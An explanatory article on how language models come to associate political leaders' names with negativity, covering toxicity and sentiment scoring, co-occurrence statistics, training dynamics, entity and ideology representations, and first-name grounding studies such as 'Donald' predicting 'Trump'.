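# Negative associations with named political leaders in language models

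## What it means for a model to associate a name with something negative

Language models learn about people from the sentences in which their names appear. If many of those sentences are about scandal, conflict or blame, the name alone can make a model's output more negative, even when the rest of the text gives no reason for it. Political leaders are the usual test case, but the effect is easy to see with pop singers. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, ran short sentences through a toxicity model, a program that rates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be rude, hateful or abusive. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69, although only the name differs.

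The proposed explanation is that a model learns the meaning of a name from the phrases around it, as it does with other words. If those phrases are often negative, "a trained model might inadvertently associate negativity to that name", which would bias its predictions for other sentences containing the name. The scores establish that the name made a difference, but not that hostile text about Timberlake was the reason, because the experiment examined only the model's outputs and not the text it had learned from.

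A negative association is a shift towards negative words, labels or judgements that the name alone causes. The basic test is a name swap, which changes the name, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the output changes. The test is valid only where the name should not affect the output. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores, since the sentiment of these sentences depends on the name. The score for "I hate Rihanna" should stay the same when another name replaces hers.

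### How a model learns from text

A language model predicts the next word in a text. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". Models are trained by making such predictions over billions of words. After each one, the training program compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its neural network, to make that word more probable next time. Without anyone specifying which facts to keep, the model learns that dahlias are flowers and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. If "The professor said that he" appears often enough in the training text, the model may also come to link professors with men. In the same way, it may come to link a surname with allegations if "denied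 the allegations" follows that name in thousands of news reports.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that one can picture as a point in space. Training moves these points, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up close together. For example, "sweet" lies closer to "honey" and "candy" than to "soup". A politician's name is one token or a few, and its position also depends on the contexts in which it appears.

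Next-word training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on many thousands of requests paired with suitable responses. Developers then usually add preference alignment, which uses pairs of responses to the same request to make the preferred response more probable. Both stages can change how a chatbot writes about a leader, but they build on the weights learned in next-word training.

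A chatbot is a text generator: it picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats. A classifier returns a label or a number instead, and it learns from examples that people have labelled by hand. The simplest kind, naive Bayes, does this by counting. To estimate how typical a word *w* is of a class *c*, such as "negative review", it computes

P(*w* | *c*) = (count of *w* in *c* + 1) / (number of words in *c* + size of the vocabulary).

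Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy training set with three negative film reviews (14 words in all), two positive ones (9 words) and a vocabulary of 20. One of the positive reviews reads "the most fun film of the summer". The formula gives "summer" a probability of 2/29 in the positive class and 1/34 in the negative class. The first is more than twice the second, so the classifier will treat "summer" as evidence of praise, only because the word appeared once in a positive review. A name that turns up mainly in comments labelled as abusive would become evidence of abuse by the same arithmetic. The models in the 2019 experiment were neural networks, which weigh words in combination and can take account of context, but they also learn from whatever words happen to accompany a label.

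The distinction between generators and classifiers is less clear than it used to be, because a chatbot will also label a text if asked. Researchers now often use language models as judges in this way.

### Toxicity is not the same as negativity

For most of the past decade, the usual source of toxicity scores was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of the service's use in research, reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the service's last day as 31 December 2026.

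A toxicity score of 0.90 is hard to interpret. Hartmann and colleagues explain that it expresses the model's confidence that a text is toxic, on the artificial assumption that half of all texts are. It does not mean that nine in ten readers would take offence, or that the comment is worse than one scoring 0.80. To act on a score, someone has to choose a cut-off, and researchers often choose 0.7. That cut-off would flag the 2019 sentence about hating Justin Timberlake but not the one about hating Rihanna.

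A sentiment score measures how positive or negative a text is. Prabhakaran and colleagues also ran their sentences through a sentiment model, which scores from -1 to +1, and the ranking differed from the one for toxicity. The sentence about hating Rihanna was the most negative at -0.60, followed by those about Taylor Swift (-0.40), Timberlake (-0.30) and Katy Perry (-0.10). The Rihanna sentence was also the least toxic of the four, followed by those about Swift (0.74), Perry (0.80) and Timberlake. A finding about a name on one scale therefore cannot be assumed to hold on the other.

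Ordinary text shows the same gap. "Unemployment doubled under this government" is negative but civil. *Impact of Sentiment Detection to Recognize Toxic and Subversive Online Comments* (2018) describes a Reddit dataset in which a mention of sexual body parts counts as highly toxic even in a cheerful sentence. Across three collections of comments, the study's simplest method found correlations between sentiment and toxicity of about -0.24 to -0.38, so more negative comments tended to be more toxic, but the link was loose. *Towards Measuring Adversarial Twitter Interactions against Candidates in the US Midterm Elections* (Hua, Ristenpart and Naaman, 2020) compared a sentiment tool with the toxicity tool Perspective on 100 hand-checked tweets. Of the tweets Perspective flagged at a threshold of 0.7, 90% were hostile, against 66% for the sentiment tool. The sentiment tool caught more of the hostile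 tweets, 78% against 61%.

"The mayor lost her house in the flood" is a sad sentence, but it does not criticise the mayor. The relevant measure here is target-oriented sentiment, the attitude a sentence expresses towards one named person, as distinct from its overall tone. A model that associates a name with something negative only because the name appears in gloomy texts does not distinguish tone from attitude. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) uses language models to score what politicians say about one another, and instructs them to judge the speaker's view of the people named and disregard those people's circumstances.

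### From text about a leader to a decision about a comment

The argument in this field has four steps, and each needs its own evidence. People write about a leader, and a model forms a representation of the leader's name from that text. The representation affects the model's output, which somebody then uses to moderate comments, analyse documents or answer a question.

Abuse that appears near a person's name may not be aimed at that person. Hua and colleagues collected 1.7 million tweets involving 786 candidates for the US House of Representatives in 2018. One of them, the Republican Omar Navarro, was running against the Democrat Maxine Waters, a prominent critic of President Trump. Of 100 replies to Navarro that software had flagged as hostile, 91 were hostile, but only 18 were hostile to him. Many users were attacking Waters instead. In a broader sample of flagged tweets that mentioned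 a candidate, 56% contained hostility aimed at that candidate. A model that learns from which words appear together can easily associate the hostility with the wrong name.

In *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis*, Field and Tsvetkov (2019) tested how much of a word's emotional connotation a model stores with the word itself. They used vectors from BERT, a language model of the time, to predict how positive or negative people had rated each of some 2,000 words. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.83, which fell to 0.70 when they hid the word and gave BERT only the surrounding sentences. The difference presumably comes from what BERT had stored about the word in training. The test used dictionary words rather than names, but Field and Tsvetkov also found that the vectors for people tended to reflect how the training text had portrayed them.

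At the third link, the association has to affect the model's output, as it did in the scores above. It may also affect which adjectives a chatbot chooses, or lead a model used as a judge to give different verdicts on the same sentence depending on which politician it names. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports verdicts that vary in this way.

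The effects of a negative association depend on how the model is used. In moderation, if a leader's name raises the toxicity score, the filter would remove more comments about that leader, including civil ones. In a study of speeches, part of the hostility that the researcher measures would come from the model. In conversation, the model would describe the leader more negatively than the facts support. The association can also affect later models, since developers have used toxicity classifiers to remove text from training data. Hartmann and colleagues describe how such filtering disproportionately discards African-American English and LGBTQ content. It seems likely that it could also disproportionately discard text about heavily criticised people, but that is an extrapolation from dialects and identities to names.

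### Why politicians

Politicians are constantly in the news, but some get far more attention than others. In the seven weeks Hua and colleagues observed, Nancy Pelosi's tweets drew 82,100 replies, while those of another candidate, Erika Stotts Pearson, drew five. A model has far more material from which to form a fixed picture of Pelosi than of Stotts Pearson.

Much of the writing about political leaders is hostile, since a major purpose of political writing is to criticize people in power. In the 2019 tests, the names of political leaders and actors were associated with more toxicity than the names of musicians and athletes. But all the names came from a list of controversial people, so the comparison does not extend to politicians in general.

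The last reason is that politicians share their first names with other people. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) compares counts of media mentions with the 1990 US census. Donald Trump had 2.8 million mentions, more than seven times as many as Hillary Clinton, and Donald was the 15th most common first name among American men. (Hillary ranked 788th among women.) Web text therefore gives a badly distorted sample of people called Donald, nearly all of whom never make the news. A model trained on it can treat the first name alone as referring to the politician. Grounding here means treating a name as referring to one specific person even where the text does not say who is meant. The paper found signs of this in several models, and gives the hypothetical example of a screening program that rejects a job applicant because he is called Donald.

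### A person, a party, a group

People who complain that a model is "biased against" a leader may mean any of three effects, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

A negative association with a person attaches to the individual's name, so it should persist when the comparison is with someone of the same party, sex and background. Timberlake and Rihanna, the pair in the opening example, are poor evidence of such an association because they differ in sex and race as well as in name. Katy Perry and Taylor Swift are a better match, and their toxicity scores still differ by 0.06, but a single sentence is weak evidence for any conclusion.

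A model can lean towards or against a party even when no person is named. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) presents models with real parliamentary motions and changes only the party named as the source, so any drop in support for the same motion is due to the party label. The drops were stronger and more consistent than the gains, and GPT-4o-mini was less supportive of motions attributed to right-wing parties in all three political systems tested. Models do not all lean the same way. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) measured how strongly the words "democrat" and "republican" activate emotion words in networks of associations. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness were tied more closely to Democrats in Llama 3, and more closely to Republicans in Mistral and in the human participants.

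A stereotype about a group concerns everyone in it, whether or not they are named. In early tests, Jigsaw found that its Perspective tool rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported a score of 32% for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% for the same sentence with "a French man". Jigsaw later retrained the model to weaken such links, and *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) found them reduced but still present. That work targeted identity words, so it doesn't show whether the model treats the names of individuals fairly.

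In practice, a single score combines these effects. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) computed bias scores for individual politicians, which averaged slightly positive (0.040) for the left and centre and slightly negative (-0.052) for the right and far right. But the ten politicians with the most favourable scores were all women, although women made up only about a fifth of the dataset. A low score for a right-wing man could therefore reflect his party, his sex, his own press coverage or some mixture of these. To isolate the effect of his name, a tester would have to swap it with the names of other men in his party, and then check how the model treats the party's label on its own.

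## How negative contexts become a negative association

A name can acquire a negative association if it repeatedly appears with negative words in the training text, even if no sentence gives an opinion of the person.

### Counting words

Suppose someone cuts a large collection of news into a million short windows of text. The word "corrupt" occurs in 10,000 of them, or 1%. An invented politician, leader A, appears in 2,000 windows, and 100 of those (5%) also contain "corrupt". If the name and the word had nothing to do with each other, only about 20 windows would contain both. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), a standard measure of how strongly two words go together, puts the difference on a logarithmic scale:

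PMI(A, "corrupt") = log2( P("corrupt" | A) / P("corrupt") ) = log2(0.05 / 0.01) ≈ 2.3.

A PMI of 0 means the word is as common near the name as anywhere else, and each additional point means it is twice as common near the name. If "corrupt" appeared in 1% of all windows but only 0.25% of those naming a particular athlete, its PMI with her name would be -2.

The count does not depend on what the sentences mean. "A is corrupt", "the court found that A was not corrupt" and "A promised to jail corrupt officials" each add one to the total, so an anti-corruption campaigner can have a higher PMI than a politician who secretly takes bribes. The measure is also unreliable for obscure people, because a councillor who appears in 20 windows reaches the same 2.3 if just one of them contains the word.

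### From counts to predictions

A language model keeps no table of counts, but next-word training pushes it towards much the same result. For a given context, the model computes a score *s* for every word *v* in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(*v*) = exp(*s_v*) / Σ_u exp(*s_u*).

If the word that actually comes next is *w*, the training program tries to reduce the loss, −log p(*w*). A small step of size η in that direction changes the scores as follows:

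- the score of *w* rises by η(1 − p(*w*));
- the score of every other word *v* falls by η p(*v*).

Say the model gives "corrupt" a probability of 0.01 after "Leader A is", while the training text continues that way 5% of the time. Averaged over many mentions, the push on the score of "corrupt" is proportional to 0.05 − p. It points upwards until p reaches 0.05, and then it vanishes. If the word follows the average politician's name 1% of the time, the model now rates it five times as probable after A's name, the same ratio as in the counts. (In a real network the program adjusts weights that many contexts share, so what the model learns about one name can spill over to similar ones.)

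Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed this accumulation in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the training of OLMo, a model with publicly available intermediate versions, and added passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. After each appearance, the log probability of phrases from the passage jumped, then partly fell back, and the gains added up over the repeats. Verbatim repetition produced larger jumps than paraphrase but also faster forgetting, and by step 2,000 the two had reached a similar level. If associations with names behave like these invented facts, years of negative coverage should have a lasting effect, while the effect of a single week should mostly fade.

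Language models tend to recall facts more reliably when those facts appear often in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in OLMo's training text and the probability that the model recalls it correctly. This correlation does not prove that frequency causes better recall. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) applied causal inference to 32 models and concluded that how often terms appear together in training text influences the factual predictions of BERT-like models. Experiments that alter the training text are a more direct test.

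Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that language models learn which words appear near each other more easily than they learn what sentences assert. They trained existing models further on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria, each worded in ten ways. The models then answered direct questions almost perfectly, but they gave the city nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". One model, LLaMA 3 8B, scored 100% on direct questions, 58% on multiple choice and 39% on questions that required combining two facts. When the training text conveyed the same facts only indirectly, in passages where proximity alone did not identify the right city, the last two scores rose to 99% and 93%.

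By the same logic, training on a thousand sentences saying that A is not corrupt could strengthen the link between A and corruption. However, the result comes from brief training on a tiny collection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn common facts in ordinary training because those facts appear in so many variations. The charges against a famous leader also appear in many variations. The concern is how training on thousands of such sentences changes a model's weights. The result does not mean that a current chatbot misreads "not" in a sentence in its prompt.

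### A skewed sample of a life

Even a model that learned perfectly from its training text would get a distorted picture of a politician, because people don't write about a random sample of what politicians do.

Coverage bias concerns who gets written about and how much. Field and Tsvetkov scored the top-ranked tennis players of 2016 for how powerful news articles made them seem, using a measure that combined the wording with the number of mentions. Men averaged 0.57 and women 0.52. The gap disappeared when they left out the number of mentions, which suggests that journalists wrote about the men more often but did not describe them as more powerful.

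Editors prefer to print stories about conflict, failure and surprise rather than routine events, and a modest preference can have a large effect on coverage. If a leader spends 2 days in every 100 on a scandal, and a scandal day produces ten times as much text as an ordinary one, the scandal makes up about 17% (20/118) of everything written about that leader.

Reporting bias is the habit of leaving out what readers already assume. Newspapers do not report that a minister filed her tax return on time, so a model sees little text about honest conduct and has no good way to learn how common it is. News coverage of an allegation may also last a month, while its withdrawal gets a paragraph. The bias can also favor politicians, since campaign websites and official biographies omit unflattering facts.

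Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that text also reflects the public discourse of its time. A model trained on a decade of articles about an investigation into a leader will keep the negative association long after the matter is settled.

Negative associations also spread to bystanders named in the same text. Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov (2019) collected 27,602 articles containing the word "metoo" from 1,576 outlets for *Contextual Affective Analysis*, a study of the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment. They kept articles that mentioned the movement only in passing, reasoning that naming people alongside it "implicitly associates them with these events". A senator asked for comment appears in the same paragraphs as the accused, and so does the reporter. As a result, a language model can wrongly accuse reporters of the misconduct they covered.

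### Reading reputation from a name's vector

Field and Tsvetkov tested whether a model stores the skewed picture with the name itself. They used BERT and a similar model, ELMo, in which the vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. They wanted to use these vectors to measure three qualities that social psychologists use to describe how people come across: power, sentiment (how good or bad someone seems) and agency (how active someone seems).

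They started with a lexicon of more than 20,000 English words that people had rated from 0 to 1 on each quality. For each word, they averaged its vectors from 42,306 film plots on Wikipedia. They then fitted a regression on 16,007 of the words to predict the human rating from the vector, and tested it on 2,000 others. To score a person, they put the vector of the person's name into the same regression.

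High-agency nouns tend to be people and low-agency nouns objects, so a regression might learn to tell people from objects instead of predicting agency. As a check, Field and Tsvetkov devised a second method, affect subspace projection. It pairs words that have similar vectors but opposite ratings, such as "skillful" and "clumsy", finds the direction in which such pairs differ most, and measures how far along that direction a name lies.

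The regression's predictions for the held-out words correlated with the human ratings as follows:

| Quality | BERT, word visible | BERT, word masked | ELMo, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Power | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Agency | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The projection method gave lower but still substantial correlations with ELMo (0.76 for sentiment, 0.65 for power and 0.63 for agency).

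Masking replaces the word with a blank, so BERT has only the rest of the sentence to use. Based on the squared correlations, the predictions account for 69% of the variation in sentiment ratings when the word is visible and 49% when it is masked. The drop reflects what BERT had stored about the word. In Field and Tsvetkov's example, BERT may score "king" as powerful because kings were powerful in its training text, regardless of what the king is doing in the sentence.

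The 20 points don't measure everything BERT stores with a word, and the true amount could well be larger. A word and its context carry some of the same information, because a sentence in which "cowardly" fits already reveals a good deal about the missing word. BERT is also trained to predict masked words, so the vector for a blank probably contains a prediction of the missing word.

The tests above used dictionary words. To test the method on people, Field and Tsvetkov took the 20 most powerful people of 2016 according to *Forbes* magazine and computed a power score for each from American news articles of that year. The ranking from the ELMo regression had a correlation of 0.51 with the magazine's. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT, and 0.17 for BERT with the names masked, but neither was statistically significant. Ranking people by how often the articles mentioned them gave a higher correlation,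 0.61. The vectors seem to carry some information about a person's power, but 20 people are too few to say how much.

For names of more than one word, Field and Tsvetkov kept only the vector of the first word, so "Theresa" stood for Theresa May. The three women on the list, May, Angela Merkel and Janet Yellen, scored lower than men of similar rank. Field and Tsvetkov note that other people with the same first names may have affected the vectors.

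The most informative test used articles in which people's reputations did not match their current situations. The articles covered a sexual misconduct allegation against the comedian Aziz Ansari, and human annotators had ranked the people in them by how powerful they seemed. The models had to pick the more powerful of two people, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Names visible | Names masked |
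|---|---|---|
| BERT, regression (383 pairs) | 41.8% | 49.6% |
| BERT, projection (383 pairs) | 49.3% | 59.0% |
| BERT, regression (49 pairs) | 42.9% | 53.1% |
| BERT, projection (49 pairs) | 49.0% | 55.1% |

Field and Tsvetkov tested ELMo only with names visible, and it scored between 36.7% and 44.9%. They explain that the #MeToo movement brought down men who had long been powerful, such as the film producer Harvey Weinstein. The training text had presumably portrayed these men as powerful, and the vectors carried that portrayal into articles about their fall.

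The vectors did worse than chance for ELMo and for BERT with the regression, but about as well as chance for BERT with the projection. The pairs also reuse the same people, so they provide less evidence than 383 independent pairs would. The explanation is convincing because masking the names helped in all four comparisons, although it had hurt on the dictionary words. Information stored with a name improves a model's reading when the new text agrees with the old, and harms it when the two conflict. The test measured power, so the claim that a bad reputation would carry over into new text in the same way is an inference.

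### The tone of events and the role of a person

Field and Tsvetkov also scored characters in film plots, where the villains are well known. The Joker in *The Dark Knight* had the most negative sentiment, as expected, but René Belloq, the villain of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, scored surprisingly well. The Joker "burns" and "rigs explosives", while Belloq "arrives" and "performs a ceremonial opening". The vectors reflect the sentences in which Belloq's name appears rather than his role in the whole story. Characters who die score too low because death is a negative event, even when the reader feels only sympathy for them.

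Both errors can affect politicians. The name of a president who visits the scene of every flood, or of an opposition leader whom the police keep arresting, will appear near words about disaster or crime. Another leader may do great harm through decrees that newspapers describe in dull procedural language.

One way round the problem is to look at who does what to whom. Field and colleagues did this in their study of #MeToo coverage by scoring people through verbs. Crowd workers had labelled what each verb implies about its subject and object. In "she amuses him", for example, she has agency, but he has more power. The method was correct on 71.4% of the 49 pairs of people it could compare. Its success may also come partly from scoring the vectors of the verbs rather than those of the names. A verb's vector still reflects the words around it, including names, so the reputation stored with a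 name can affect the result indirectly.

A current model can take in far more context than ELMo could, so it would presumably recognise Belloq as the villain if given the whole plot summary. This ability helps when the model reads a document about a leader, but much less when the prompt contains little besides the name.

### How a current model builds up a person

Most current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, often about 30 in the smaller models that researchers study. Each token has a vector that passes through the stack, and every layer adds to it. The two main parts of a layer are attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately.

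*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the usual account of how a language model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Early attention heads combine the pieces of the name in its last token. Feed-forward blocks then add facts about Merkel to that token's vector. Finally, the last token of the prompt retrieves the fact that completes the sentence.

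The middle step matters most for negative associations because the model seems to retrieve facts about a person before it selects the relevant one. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case in which a "Michael Jordan" feature, a pattern of activity that represents the basketball player, adds related facts whenever it is active. If a leader's name also triggers allegations, they could influence an answer about an unrelated topic.

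Researchers disagree about how compact this machinery is. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that respond consistently to one person or place. In the base model Qwen2.5-7B, they found a candidate for each of 200 well-known names, nearly all in the first six layers. Reversing the neuron for Barack Obama cut the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of its normal level and left recall about Donald Trump at 99.6%. The neuron passed this kind of test for 131 of the 200 names. The researchers then replaced names in questions with an "X" and switched on the matching neuron. On questions the model could normally answer, the correct answer was among its five most probable next tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they switched on the wrong neuron.

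Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, which suggests that it represents the man rather than a string of letters. But in the study's list, Troy and Helen of Troy share a neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, so at least some of these neurons may respond to the last word of a name. Only 26 of the 48 people on the list had a neuron that passed, and the effects were weaker in other model families.

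Hochman and colleagues argue that a fact is spread across several places in a model. For 2,000 prompts in each of two models, they searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer correctly. The sets averaged about six layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B. In more than 80% of cases, a different and usually deeper set of layers could also produce the same answer. They caution that a model may not use these backup routes in normal operation. The two findings are compatible if an early neuron identifies the person and many later components supply the facts. In that case, deleting a single allegation would be harder than making the model forget the person.

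Language models represent well-known people more reliably. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tried to reconstruct complete names from the last token's vector alone. Their best models reconstructed up to 65% of names, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences. Success depended more on how often a name occurred in training text than on its length.

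All of this work concerns neutral facts and identities. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* examines attitudes, and reports that a single direction in a model's activations captures most of the difference between positive and negative text, and that changing the activations along this direction changes the output. A name could therefore carry a negative association by shifting a token's vector toward the negative end of that direction. None of these experiments tested this for politicians.

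### Political position

The closest evidence about politicians concerns their political positions, which researchers can check against voting records. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three models to generate a statement by each of the 552 members of the US Congress of 2019 to 2021, counting the president. They recorded the activity of every attention head just before the statement began. For each head, they trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the head's activity, to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. This score places lawmakers between -1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative) according to their votes.

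The best probes ranked politicians they had not been trained on with correlations of 0.85 to 0.86, compared with about 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled scores. More flexible, non-linear probes barely outperformed the linear ones. Without further training, the same probes also predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so the models probably had not merely memorised the lawmakers' scores.

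Party accounts for most of the 0.85 correlation, because American parties are so far apart. If two parties of equal size did not overlap on the scale, a probe that identified everyone's party but ordered the members within each party at random would achieve 0.75. The models evidently encode some differences within parties as well.

The prompt in that experiment called each person a politician and asked for a statement, so the political setting might have led the model to work out a position. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) removed that setting by asking models only to reverse the letters of each name. Probes could still predict ideology, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, roughly what knowing only the person's party would give. Party is irrelevant to spelling a name backwards, so the models had apparently activated information about it just from reading the name.

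With the original style of prompt, the correlations were lower for members of the European Parliament, between 0.42 and 0.67. These members had served from 1999 to 2004, but US lawmakers from the same years scored 0.80 to 0.87, so how long ago they served does not explain the gap. Nourji suggests that English training text mentions European members less often, which would fit the general pattern that models perform best on frequent names.

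A model can represent a senator as conservative without having a negative association with her, but the political direction does affect what the model writes. Kim and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activity of the most predictive heads while the models wrote about subjects such as abortion and immigration, and the text became more liberal or more conservative accordingly. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) describes a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a direction learned from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The first five layers barely distinguished Republican from Democratic tweets, but the distinction was clear and stable from layer 14 on.

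Tam then changed the activity at layer 18 while the model completed the phrase "Bernie Sanders represents". With the partisan component removed, the model continued with Vermont and the US Senate. When Tam pushed the activity to the left, the model called Sanders "a champion of the working class", and when Tam pushed it to the right, the model wrote of "the radical left". These are single completions under a strong intervention, but they show that a model can have both friendly and hostile associations with the same person. Even with the partisan component removed, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care", so some of the slant must lie outside the direction Tam had found.

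## How a first name comes to stand for one person

Most of the experiments described so far used full names, which usually identify one person, but a sentence about "Donald" could be about any of the many men with that name. In 2020, Shwartz and colleagues tested whether language models still associate such a name with one particular person. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the results remain the most direct evidence on the question.

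### Predicting the surname

In the first experiment, the researchers gave each model a text ending in a first name and recorded the model's most probable next word. They counted "Trump" after "Donald" as a sign of grounding. The names came from two lists, one of the people most discussed in US news in 2018 and one of influential people of the past millennium. Each name appeared on its own, after "A new report from CNN says that", after "A newly published biography of", and after "I want to introduce you to my best friend".

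The table gives the percentage of people whose surname each model predicted, averaged over the four settings.

| Model | Main training text | People in the news | People from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Fiction | 5.3% | 17.2% |
| TransformerXL | Wikipedia | 15.2% | 42.2% |
| XLNet-large | Web | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| GPT2-small | Web | 38.0% | 27.7% |
| GPT2-XL | Web | 44.7% | 33.6% |

OpenAI's GPT2 models, released in 2019 and trained on web pages that included news but not Wikipedia, were by far the most likely to supply a newsmaker's surname. TransformerXL did better with historical figures, and GPT, which was trained on fiction, rarely predicted a newsmaker at all. Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the type of training text probably explains at least part of the variation. The models also differ in design, which makes the effect of the training text hard to isolate. XLNet was also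 trained on web text, yet it predicted fewer than half as many newsmakers as GPT2-XL.

A model's size affects how often it completes a first name with a newsmaker's surname, even when the training text stays the same. Given only the first name, the smallest GPT2 model predicted 22.5% of the newsmakers' surnames, the two middle ones 33.8% and 43.7%, and the largest, GPT2-XL, 50.7%. After the CNN opening, all four scored between 62% and 66%, so the larger models apparently needed less context to predict the surname.

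The next table shows how GPT2-XL continued eight first names. A dash means the most probable next word was not a surname. Where the model began with a middle initial, the percentage is for the initial.

| First name | On its own | CNN report | Biography | Best friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump 70.8% | Trump 99.0% | Trump 93.2% | Trump 34.1% |
| Hillary | Clinton 80.9% | Clinton 91.6% | Clinton 82.9% | Clinton 46.5% |
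| Bernie | Sanders 66.8% | Sanders 95.9% | Sanders 84.8% | Sanders 24.9% |
| Marco | Rubio 15.2% | Rubio 98.1% | Polo 68.4% | – |
| Benjamin | Netanyahu 10.8% | Netanyahu 78.9% | Franklin 61.3% | – |
| Elizabeth | – | Warren 90.1% | Taylor 17.1% | – |
| Robert | B. Reich 2.1% | Mueller 82.2% | F. Kennedy 13.5% | – |
| Richard | B. Spencer 2.1% | Nixon 17.3% | Nixon 76.8% | – |

A surname is a natural guess after "A new report from CNN says that Donald". It is much less natural when the first name follows "my best friend", but the politician's surname was still the most probable next word for three of the eight names.

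Whether a first name behaves this way seems to depend on the famous person's share of all the text in which the name appears, not on fame alone. Robert Mueller, who led the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, had 322,466 media mentions, more than three times as many as Bernie Sanders. But Robert was the third most common male name in the census and Bernie only the 757th, so Mueller shares his first name with Robert Kennedy, Robert Reich and a great many private citizens, while Sanders shares his with few people. Trump is unusual because he dominates the text about a very common name, Donald.

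### What a likely surname establishes

Shwartz and colleagues describe the surname's probability as a lower bound on the evidence for grounding. Writers also refer to Hillary Clinton as "Hillary Rodham Clinton", "H.R.C." or just "Hillary", so a model could go on to write about her without choosing "Clinton" as the next word. If "Trump" follows "Donald" only in text about Donald Trump, which is nearly true, a simple product captures the reasoning:

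P("Trump" comes next) = P(the text is about Trump) × P("Trump" comes next, given that the text is about Trump).

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so the probability that the text is about Trump must be at least the probability that his surname comes next. Suppose writers who meant Trump would add his surname 80% of the time after the best-friend opening. GPT2-XL's 34.1% probability for the surname would then imply a 43% chance that the text was about him.

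The product describes the text the model would write, but it does not establish that the model represents a particular man before it writes the surname. A program that only counted pairs of words would also predict "Trump" after "Donald" if the pair were common enough, without containing any information about who Trump is. But it would give the same probability whatever came before "Donald", whereas GPT2-XL's probability for "Trump" ranged from 34.1% to 99.0%. The model also switched from predicting "Netanyahu" to predicting "Franklin" when the text mentioned a biography. It evidently used the context, though perhaps only to identify the kind of text and the surnames common in it.

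It is also unclear what would count as a mistake. GPT2-XL learned to predict web pages, and a page that introduces a best friend named Donald may well be satire or a profile of somebody in Trump's circle. So 34.1% could be a reasonable estimate for the web, though it is a very bad one for a user writing about an actual friend.

### Recognising a name from the text that follows

In a second experiment, the researchers studied whole passages. They used about 200 of the most common male and female first names in the United States, plus the newsmakers' first names. Each model completed the phrase "[name] is a" 50 times for each name, in up to 150 tokens. The researchers then removed the name from each text and trained classifiers to tell, for each pair of names of the same sex, which name had started it.

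Each name's score is its average F1 against the other names. F1 combines how often the classifier was right when it assigned a text to a name with how many of that name's texts it found. Guessing would give about 0.5, and the average name in GPT2-XL scored 0.549. Bernie scored 0.966, Donald 0.922, Hillary 0.869 and Barack 0.832.

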